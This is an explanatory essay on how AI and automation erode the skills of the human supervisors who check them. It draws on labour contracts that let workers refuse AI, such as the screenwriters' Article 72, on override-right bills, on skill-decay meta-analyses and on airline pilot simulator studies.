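# Optional AI Use at Work and the Skills of Human Supervisors

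## Why AI supervisors need skill, and how free choice might protect it

Many employers now give staff artificial intelligence (AI) tools that draft, calculate, diagnose or write code, while a person stays responsible for the result. That person, the supervisor, checks the AI system's work and steps in when it fails, whether or not she manages anyone. Under an asymmetric opt-in rule (a descriptive label, not an established legal term), a worker may choose to use AI but her employer may not require it. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that Hollywood's screenwriters have a rule of this kind in their contract. An AI mandate is an employer's requirement that workers use AI, either stated in a policy or built into targets and performance reviews.

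Suppose an engineer calculates the loads on building frames at a firm with an opt-in rule. An AI system can do most of her calculations faster than she can. She may use it if she chooses, but nobody may order her to. Five years later, the firm relies on her to check the system's calculations and redo them when they look wrong. How has her skill changed over those five years?

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also requires that overseers be able to override or disregard a system's output, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*,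 count among the Act's main safeguards. An engineer with only this right would see the AI's answer every time and then accept or refuse it, whereas under an opt-in rule she could start work without using AI.

Some skills are not worth protecting. Few people regret that automatic gearboxes made manual gear-changing unnecessary, and Macnamara, Berber and colleagues accept in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) that near-perfect AI could make some human expertise unnecessary too. According to Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), losing skills becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to fix when they go wrong.

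### Skill fade, failure to acquire skill and automation bias

A supervisor can miss an error for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI, is the most useful measure for telling these reasons apart.

Two accountants at a Finnish IT services company show how people can lose a skill, or never acquire it, when software does the work. The company had used specialised software for over a decade to handle the depreciation of fixed assets, a notoriously complicated part of Finnish tax reporting, and then withdrew it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed the staff afterwards for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. One accountant had known how to do the work but lost part of that knowledge while the software did it for her. This is skill fade, the decline of a skill through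 lack of practice. Her colleague, who had never handled fixed assets before the software arrived, failed to acquire the skill because the software did the work that would have taught her. The software followed fixed rules and was not a learning system, and only three employees had used both it and its replacement, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

It also shows that such losses can build up unnoticed, since nobody at the company saw that anything was missing while the software ran. After the switch, the accountants failed for two years to allocate certain depreciation differences, because the old program had always done it and they did not know the step existed. Macnamara and colleagues give a reason to expect the same with AI. People who give up a task altogether know they are out of practice, but a surgeon or radiologist who works with an AI assistant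 still performs the task every day, with good results. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) describes this as a false impression of repetition.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is different from skill loss, and highly skilled people have it too. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI tools for clinical notes, cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians dropped a correct initial judgement in about 5 percent of cases after the software gave them wrong advice. Macnamara and colleagues observe that the bias disappears when the tool is removed. A faded skill does not return as soon as the tool is gone. When tested without the AI, a biased expert performs well, an expert whose skill has faded performs worse than she used to, and a novice who never learned the skill has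 no better earlier performance to compare with.

"Skill decay" and "skill erosion" usually mean skill fade, while *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses "never-skilling" for a competency that never forms. "Deskilling" is the general term for both kinds of loss when technology takes over the work. It also has an older meaning, associated with the labour theorist Harry Braverman, in which managers deliberately break up skilled work so that they can hire cheaper staff. The accountants' loss of skill was not deskilling in this older sense, because their employer had no such plan.

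### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why automation weakens the people who supervise it. It deals mainly with process plants, where operators watched over automatic controls. Bainbridge argues that designers see operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

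An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that monitoring does not exercise. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. After a long spell of monitoring, a once-expert operator may handle the plant like a beginner. She may push it into oscillation and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the original fault or from her own correction. Something is also probably wrong with the process when she takes over, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the person who takes over needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

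Diagnostic skill has the same problem. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what follows. They will understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Her paper thus already describes both skill fade in experienced operators and failure to acquire skill in their successors.

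Operators also cannot simply watch more carefully. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Gan and Gan distinguish lacking this picture from losing skill, since an expert who has not followed the current situation may still be an expert.

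She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on training. Later research supports the basic trade-off. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that greater automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened people's performance when they had to resume manual control.

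Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems that complete many steps of a task with little human direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's supervisor has to follow plans, tool calls and long written outputs that arrive faster than she can read them, and she needs knowledge of the task to judge them. Handing over more of the task gives her fewer chances to use that knowledge.

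Gan and Gan model an employer that foresees its staff losing skill and still lets it happen. In their model, human skill and an automated checker both help to find errors, so a better checker makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker works. In one numerical illustration, the better checker raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent at an organisation with a weaker checker. The numbers come from chosen parameters rather than any real workplace, but they show that poor preparation need not come from carelessness, since an employer can foresee the loss of skill and still find practice too expensive.

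### The argument from free choice

Workers may have stronger reasons than employers to preserve practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She told the story to show how much skill matters to the people who have it, though it is only one anecdote. The operators regained the practice that automation had taken away because they were able to switch to manual control. Tech Policy Press' *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI* similarly describes skilled workers deciding for themselves which parts of the job to automate with AI and which to keep.

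The case that an opt-in rule preserves the skill needed for supervision can then be set out in five premises:

1. Unaided practice keeps skill alive, and AI use displaces that practice.
2. The rule leaves workers really free to refuse AI.
3. Workers who are free to refuse AI practise enough without it.
4. The people who keep their skill become the supervisors.
5. That skill helps them catch AI errors.

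*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of the two claims in the premise about practice. Each person has a skill *s* between a floor *η* and a maximum of 1. Her skill rises towards 1 at the rate *ε*(1 − *s*) while she works unaided, and changes at the rate *ε*(*η* − *s*) while she uses AI, falling towards the floor. The constant *ε* sets the speed of both changes. Frigerio and colleagues take from earlier research that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. If the engineer's half-life is six months, only about a thousandth of any difference in starting skill remains after five years, which is ten half-lives. Her skill by then depends almost entirely on how she has divided her time between unaided work and work with AI. If she switches often and uses AI for a share *p* of her time, her skill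 settles around 1 − (1 − *η*)*p*. With a floor of zero, using AI half the time leaves her at 0.5, and using it four-fifths of the time leaves her at 0.2.

These equations assume that the premise is true. Real skills may fade more slowly or level off, and carefully checking AI output might also be a form of practice. The model still gives "enough" a definite meaning. If supervision requires a skill of 0.7 and the floor is zero, the engineer can hand over no more than 30 percent of her work. An opt-in rule lets her decide how much to hand over, without setting such a limit.

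The conclusion needs every premise, because each can fail while the others hold:

- If practice makes no difference to skill, or AI use does not displace it, the engineer ends up equally skilled with or without the rule, and the rule has protected nothing.
- Suppose practice does matter, but her firm sets deadlines that only AI users can meet. She has a right to refuse on paper and an AI mandate in fact.
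- Give her realistic deadlines, and she may still choose AI every morning because it is quicker. Her skill fades without anyone having forced her. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues people choose freely between AI and unaided work, and a population can nonetheless settle into heavy AI use and low average skill.
- She may practise faithfully, only for the firm to put a colleague who works with AI all day in charge of checking its output. The skill survives in the building but not in the supervisor.
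- Finally, she may get the supervising job with her skill intact and still miss the errors, because she defers to the machine or because its mistakes are unlike any she learned to spot by doing the work herself.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. Even if a premise is false, something other than free choice might preserve skill. The main alternative is required unaided practice, in which supervisors must do a set amount of work or training without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* favours making this practice an institutional requirement rather than leaving it to individual good intentions.

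No known study directly tests an asymmetric opt-in rule. Such a test would follow similar workers under an opt-in rule and under an AI mandate for several years, measuring their unaided performance at intervals and recording how often they worked without AI. It would then track who became a supervisor and how many planted errors each supervisor caught. The narrower links also lack good evidence. Gan and Gan reviewed findings from aviation and medicine, including a fall in doctors' detection rates in unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived. They found none that isolates how a change in practice affects later error detection, and they propose a long-term study to measure it. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reports a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs. The case for or against opt-in rules therefore rests on indirect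 evidence, mostly from pilots, doctors and programmers whom researchers studied for other reasons.

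## Rules that permit AI use but forbid requiring it

The best-known opt-in rule is Article 72 of the Minimum Basic Agreement, the contract that sets minimum pay and working terms for American film and television writers. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won it through a five-month strike in 2023 that was partly over AI. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, had at first offered only annual meetings about new technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

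### The screenwriters' contract

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints all seven paragraphs of Article 72, A to G. Paragraph A defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content such as text. This definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind computer-generated imagery. Under Paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a writer, so text that AI produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers.

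Paragraph C applies when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells her to work from it. The studio must tell her that AI produced the text. It may not use the text as a reason to pay her less, reduce her credit or deny her "separated rights", which are further rights that normally go to the writer who originates a story. In one of the contract's examples, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. She earns at least the minimum fee for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement for writing one without assigned material. If Writer B later revises her version, the studio owes him only the minimum for a rewrite. The Guild tells members in *Artificial Intelligence* that a studio cannot hand over an AI screenplay and pay a rewrite fee.

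Under Paragraph D, a writer needs the company's consent to use AI. She must also follow the company's policies on matters such as privacy, security and copyright, and the company may reject a use that could weaken its copyright in the script.

Paragraph E of WGA (2023), the text the Writers Guild agreed with the studios, forbids a company to require a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a program that generates what would be literary material if a person had written it. The company may still require programs that don't write, such as a plagiarism detector. Paragraph F reserves each side's legal position on AI training, and Paragraph G lets the Guild call meetings at least twice a year about how the studios use AI.

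The Guild's summary tells members that a company cannot require any use of AI software in writing services, which is broader than Paragraph E. Under the contract's wording, a studio could probably make a writer run her draft through a program that scores its pacing, as long as the program wrote no text. She would still write the draft herself, but she might get less practice at judging it.

Together, Paragraphs D and E let either the studio or the writer veto the writer's own use of AI on a script. If the two agree on whether to use it, the vetoes change nothing. If only the studio wants AI, the writer can refuse under Paragraph E, and this is the only case in which the ban on mandates affects how much she practises. If only the writer wants it, the studio can refuse under Paragraph D and she must work unaided, whereas she could have used AI if the choice had been hers alone.

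This makes screenwriting an awkward test of the argument from free choice. If screenwriters turn out to have kept their skills, the reason might be studios' worries about copyright as much as the value writers placed on practice. Many writers may also avoid AI simply because they dislike it. John Rogers, a board member of WGA West, says in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry* that the union kept the option to use AI to be "open to the future", although every writer he knows loathes it.

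The rule has already survived one renegotiation. WGA (2026) announced in April that 90.38 percent of voting members had ratified a new agreement, which runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* confirms that the new agreement keeps all the AI protections of 2023. The main addition to them requires studios to notify the Guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system.

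### Contracts that let employers assign AI work

Hollywood crews have no such right to refuse. Their union, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), reached an agreement in 2024 that continues to cover employees "assigned to utilize an AI System", including those who write its prompts or oversee it. TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting 'No' on Their Next Contract* reports that union insiders read this clause as a guarantee that AI work will go to union members. The clause also means a producer can assign a particular employee to supervise an AI system. The employee may ask for a consultation if the production schedule leaves time for one.

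Another clause bars producers from making an employee write prompts that displace a covered worker. Phil Saunders, a concept designer, told TheWrap that nobody could enforce it. His local union, the Art Directors Guild, has no minimum staffing levels, so it could not show that two illustrators were doing work that would once have taken ten.

Some of Saunders's colleagues wanted the writers' terms. "At least the writers have the ability to refuse these AI systems," said Matthew Cunningham, an industrial designer. Three people with knowledge of the preparations said IATSE's task forces had proposed similar language, but none could say at what stage it disappeared. IATSE's members ratified their contracts with 85 percent in favour. Paragraph C of the writers' contract lets a studio assign writers to adapt AI-generated material, and regulates only the disclosure, pay, credit and rights that go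 with that work. TheWrap therefore overstates the contract when it describes it as also protecting writers from having to do such adaptations.

The Animation Guild, another IATSE local, made a similar deal later that year. Producers must notify employees if a project will use generative AI, and employees may ask to discuss alternatives but cannot refuse to use it. "Studios can force you to use AI," wrote the director Mike Rianda, a member of a guild committee. In TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*, the guild explains that studios would never have accepted a ban on generative AI, and that a ban would have sent work to non-union shops. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a right to refuse, which would let willing animators use AI. If most animators refused, though, a right to refuse might affect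 a studio in much the same way as a ban. The animation studio Titmouse must also give written notice when a role will require generative AI, and the worker may then ask to discuss other methods.

Employers can keep even more control. Harvard University rejected an AI article that one of its unions had proposed. Instead, a memorandum of understanding lets the university introduce and use AI "in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns in a committee and bargain over some effects on working conditions.

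### Newsrooms and teaching

Journalists at Inside Higher Ed, a publication about universities, have a rule closer to the screenwriters'. Their union, NewsGuild (2025), announced that they had won protection from being required to use AI to complete their work. The union did not say in the announcement whether they need permission to use it, so their rule might be a free option or a double veto like the screenwriters'.

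Other newsroom contracts regulate different things. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* reports that employees of The New Republic may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" in editorial work but not as the primary means of creating that work. In principle, this could do more for skill than a right to refuse, because it also limits journalists who would willingly leave all their work to AI. However, the clause sets no numerical threshold and does not expressly forbid editors to require the complementary use. The publisher Ziff Davis must label AI-generated content, and technology workers at The New York Times have a committee that discusses the effects of AI.

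*It's in Your Contract*, from NewsGuild's parent union, CWA, counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with some language on AI. It also reports that staff at Politico won an arbitration case after management introduced AI tools without following the agreed safeguards. The case shows that a union can enforce limits on how an employer introduces AI, though it did not concern a journalist who refused to use it.

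University librarians, archivists and curators in Michigan may have the clearest free choice about whether to use AI. AFT (2026), a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers, reproduces a clause from their 2025–29 contract that leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work to their discretion. They don't need consent for each use, and a requirement to use AI would be hard to reconcile with that discretion. The employer could still dispute which uses are "appropriate".

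Two unions have proposed more explicit rules for teaching. A university union's *Union Proposal E* (2024) would let members "incorporate AI in their teaching" without requiring them to. The Seattle Education Association's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) would stop the school district from requiring AI in whole-class or small-group instruction. Under the Seattle clause, a teacher could refuse to have AI explain fractions to her class. It would not stop the district from requiring her to use AI to plan the lesson or mark the homework, though those tasks also exercise her judgement about what pupils have understood.

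School districts may resist even limited restrictions on AI. Education Week (2025) reported that contract talks in Ithaca, New York, broke down partly over a proposed ban on replacing staff with generative AI, because the district was reluctant to limit a fast-changing technology. A right to refuse to use AI is a milder demand, but it would also bind an employer for years while the tools changed.

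### Rights to override

Health workers' unions have sought a different protection, an override right, which would let workers reject an AI system's output but not work without the system. California's legislature passed a bill of this type in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according to CalMatters.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) covered clinical decision support systems, software whose predictions or recommendations inform patient care. The June 18 version would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care solely because she had overridden such a system or relied on it. Hospitals would have had to tell staff, on request, which systems they used and how those systems produced their outputs. A developer or hospital could not have escaped liability in a lawsuit by arguing that a clinician should have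 overridden the system.

That version would not have let a nurse switch the software off. The bill would have protected her for disagreeing with a warning that a patient was at high risk of sepsis, but it would not have given her a chance to assess him before seeing the warning. It would also have given the same protection to a nurse who accepted every recommendation, provided she met the usual standard of care.

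The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as an opponent. The association objected that the bill would have kept hospitals from acting against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The June text gave hospitals more room to act than this suggests, since it barred only action based *solely* on the override or reliance and left workers' duty of care intact. Newsom raised a different objection, writing that the bill would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

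Despite this veto, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He also signed Assembly Bill 1979, which, as Nonalgorithmic explains, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when such software informs care. California therefore protects that judgement in general terms but did not adopt the vetoed bill's protection against retaliation.

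The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give health professionals nationwide a more detailed right. The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the system's output, so a clinician has nothing to override until the system has produced an answer. Employers would have to allow timely overrides, train staff to use and override the software, and set up a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers. They could not punish a professional for a proper override or share data on how often a particular person overrides. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Employers could still require everyone to use the system.

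The table compares the rules by the decisions they leave to each side. "Unspecified" means that the clause or announcement does not settle the point.

| Rule | Who may start AI use? | May the employer require it? | May the worker refuse to use it? | May she override its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA contract | Writer, with company consent | Not if the program writes script material | Yes, but she may have to rewrite AI text | Unspecified |
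| Inside Higher Ed contract | Unspecified | No | Yes | Unspecified |
| Michigan librarians' contract | Employee | No, by implication | Yes | Unspecified |
| Seattle teachers' proposal | Unspecified | Not in class or small-group teaching | Yes, in that teaching | Unspecified |
| IATSE and Animation Guild contracts | Employer | Yes, with consultation on request | No | Unspecified |
| California's AB 2575 (vetoed) and the federal override bill | Employer | Yes | No | Yes |

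A rule can grant one of the rights in the last two columns without the other. The WGA contract gives a writer the right to refuse AI but does not set out what she may do with AI text that a studio assigns to her. The health bills would protect a clinician's right to disagree with a system she cannot avoid. A supervisor would benefit from both rights, because she needs practice without AI and then the authority to reject its work.

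### AI that workers cannot switch off or must edit

Opt-in rules are easiest to apply when AI is a separate program that a worker can decline to open, but employers increasingly buy software with AI built in. Suppose the structural engineer's firm requires a design package that fills in suggested beam sizes as soon as she draws a frame, and she cannot turn the suggestions off. She can still delete them and do the calculation herself, but she can no longer refuse the AI's help before seeing its answer.

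A practical test is whether she can finish the task without first seeing the AI's answer. If she cannot, an employer that requires the package also requires AI, whatever the contract says. The test should apply only to work that she may later need to check. A spam filter in her email, for example, does not reduce her practice in structural engineering. Drafters already make similar distinctions. Assembly Bill 2575 excluded spam filters, antivirus software and calculators from its definition of an automated decision system, and Article 72 excludes AI that performs operational and analytical functions.

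Article 72 is harder to apply to a studio that requires scriptwriting software with an automatic text generator. The software contains a program that can produce literary material, so requiring it appears to breach Paragraph E. The studio could reply that a writer who ignores every suggestion has not used the generator. Paragraph E has no definition of "use" that would settle the dispute.

Unions have more influence before an employer introduces new software. College staff in Spokane, Washington, left new AI features in their online teaching system switched off because their contract required discussion first, according to the National Education Association. That worked because the features could be switched off. When they can't be, workers need a say in what their employer buys. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* describes a contract in St. Paul, Minnesota, that involves teachers directly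 in choosing and buying new tools. But this is a collective right, and it would not help one teacher who wanted to work without AI when her colleagues had voted for it.

The other difficult case is a worker who never opens an AI program but must edit what it produces. Paragraph C of Article 72 allows a studio to give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and tell her to rewrite it, because she is then working on AI text rather than using a program to generate it. She keeps her pay and credit, which removes much of the studio's financial reason for the arrangement. She still loses practice at inventing a story and deciding what happens in each scene. If every job began with an AI draft, she could go years without writing a first draft, even if she refused to use AI whenever the contract let her.

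Closing this gap by letting workers refuse AI output as well would go too far for a supervisor, because checking that output is her job. An engineer who refused to look at the system's calculations could not catch its errors. A rule meant to preserve her skill could require her to check the system's calculations for some projects, but it would have to give her the right to produce her own from the beginning for others. None of the contracts described here divides her work this way or specifies how much unaided work would remain if the employer sent her more and more AI output to check.

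### What the rules were written to protect

The writers wanted to protect their income and authorship. The Authors Guild says they sought freedom from compulsory AI, as well as full pay and credit when a studio gave them AI scripts. The law firm Perkins Coie also describes the agreement as protecting members' jobs and income. Paragraph E reflects these aims by focusing on literary material, which determines pay and credit. Writing scripts is also the skill a screenwriter would need to judge an AI script, so a clause about money may unintentionally protect practice of that skill. Such clauses will not always cover the skills needed to judge AI work. The Seattle proposal, for example, leaves out lesson planning.

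IATSE and the Animation Guild mainly wanted AI work to remain union work, with union pay and conditions. NewsGuild's contracts address journalistic standards and honesty with readers as well as job security. The California and federal health bills were about professional judgement and protection from retaliation, and National Nurses United also presented AB 2575 as a way to hold developers and employers accountable for harm.

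No clause or bill described here lists preserving unaided skill as an aim. The closest is an agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted by AFT, in which the university promises to use generative AI to support employees' expertise and "not replace it". The next sentence of the agreement rules out layoffs caused by AI, which suggests that the parties were thinking more about experts' jobs than about their skills. Some workers did mention skill. Saunders said that every earlier technology he had trained on had "expanded my skill set", whereas his 11-year-old could type a prompt as well as he could.

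These rules can preserve skill, but they were not designed to, so they lack the provisions needed specifically to maintain it. They set no minimum amount of unaided work and do not provide for tests of unaided performance. The training they provide is mainly about using AI or moving to other work. IATSE's programmes cover the "effective use of AI tools" and skills that help affected members move to other jobs under its contracts. Under the federal bill, clinicians would learn how their software works and when to override it, and *Union Proposal E* would have the university show staff how they could use AI. Workers who want to remain able to do the job well without AI would have to arrange their own practice.

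## Airline pilots and the loss of practised skill

The argument from free choice assumes that unaided practice maintains skill and that AI use displaces that practice. Airlines are a good place to test this assumption because their pilots have worked with automation for decades. A modern airliner can follow its route, hold its altitude and control its speed while the pilots supervise. The pilots must still be able to fly it by hand if those systems fail.

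### How fast unused skills fade

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how well people retain skills they don't use, usually by training them on a task, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) collected 189 such results and measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. People lost almost nothing within a day but about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. After a loss that large, the average person does worse than about 92 percent of the group did at the end of training.

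The figure for a year is uncertain because only three of the results covered gaps of more than a year. Losses over shorter gaps do not rise steadily with time, averaging about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. The studies used different tasks, so the effect of time is hard to isolate. Most of the results also came from laboratories rather than workplaces.

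People also lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical tasks (1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75, over gaps of all lengths). Their accuracy declined about three times as much as their speed. Someone who returns to a task after a long break may therefore work almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes, which is a problem if their job is to catch errors.

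A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The figure for accuracy is close to the six-month half-life assumed earlier for the engineer. But she has years of experience and never stops working entirely, whereas the people in these studies had learned a task and then largely stopped doing it.

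Even a little practice may help. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that article, compared studies in which people had occasional chances to perform the task with studies in which they had none. With occasional practice, the monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by 0.06 standard deviations, equal to most of the average loss. Tatel found no similar benefit for speed. People in the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the engineer could keep much of her accuracy while still using AI for most of her work.

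The reviews differ on how well people retain tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as the checks a pilot makes before take-off. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than continuous tasks such as tracking a moving target. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found the opposite. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their result was misleading, because many of the continuous tasks in their data were also cognitive. Both reviews link heavier cognitive demands to greater skill loss.

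### Pilots tested without automation

In an airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the automatic throttle sets the engines' power, and the flight director shows a pilot who is steering by hand which way to steer. Without the autopilot and flight director, the pilot must work out corrections from the basic instruments. Pilots call this flying on raw data.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator. They flew on raw data with one engine shut down and no automatic throttle. Each pilot had to slow the aircraft, follow radio beams towards the runway in a crosswind and then, because low cloud hid the runway, climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged that 78 percent met the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 percent were tolerable but noticeably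 weaker.

Ebbatson found that the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month predicted performance, especially how steadily she held her speed, while her total flying hours did not predict any aspect of it. The correlation with recent practice was 0.44 after adjusting for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences between pilots. Career hours in less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft kept to its path or speed.

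Ebbatson used 74 measures of flying, so about four would appear related to practice by chance alone. Twelve were related to recent hand-flying and six to career experience, so the evidence for recent practice is stronger. However, these pilots had some choice over how often they flew by hand, and those who were already good at it may have done it more. The correlation would then overstate how much practice helped them.

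The study in *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less open to this objection, because how much pilots practised depended largely on whether they flew short or long routes. An airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots to take part. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) describe the same pilots in more detail in *Stirring the Pot*. Long-haul pilots had far more flying hours than short-haul pilots of the same rank, but had made far fewer recent landings.

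| Group | Average age | Average total flying hours | Average landings flown in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilot could not see the runway until the aircraft was 270 feet above the ground. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and were more likely to leave a steady height error in place instead of continually correcting it. Whether a pilot flew short or long routes predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years since flight school.

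The two groups flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340, which could explain part of the gap. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that Airbus designed the two to handle alike. The study is also better evidence about practice than about automation. Long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer, so they would get fewer landings than short-haul pilots even if neither group had an autopilot.

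Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that the airline pilots he examined fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence in basic instrument flying. They had also rated their own skills more highly than their simulator performance justified.

### Which skills survive

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots' thinking as well as their hand control. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different combinations of automation in sessions that lasted about five hours, including breaks. At one stage they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it between points on the route. The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings that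 would have identified them.

The pilots could still control the aircraft. On raw data, they went off course in only one of 48 assigned stretches of the arrival. They missed somewhat more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio navigation equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But seven misjudged when to abandon the landing and climb away, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

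Pilots had similar trouble with instrument faults. When an altimeter began to give false readings, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 69 percent checked the other altimeters, and 75 percent strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In another test, a blockage made all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen pilots slowed until they set off the stall warning, which means the wings are about to lose lift. Half of the group set it off at least four times, and one pilot did so 13 times.

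These results are compatible with the decline in hand-flying that the other studies found, because those studies measured much smaller deviations. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned height or well off course. A pilot could be rusty by the other studies' measures and still meet this standard. The navigation errors were more serious, since a pilot who descends too early may hit the ground even if she handles the controls smoothly.

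Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation or compare them with pilots who still practised the older methods. Some of the pilots they tested may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar faults. The study shows that experienced pilots had weaknesses that automation normally hid, but it does not show how much skill each pilot had lost.

### Why hand control lasts longer

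The pilots' hand control may have held up better because they still practised it. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none ever practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

The difference cannot be due to practice alone. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 1971, in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures, mental arithmetic and sense of position had deteriorated. They had practised neither kind of skill, so some skills must last longer without practice than others.

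Pilots who have thoroughly learned to control an aircraft by hand can do it with little conscious thought. They also get constant cues, because an instrument needle moves as soon as the aircraft drifts. Navigation provides fewer cues, so pilots must remember to look at the chart, work out where they are and decide what comes next before the aircraft gets there. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

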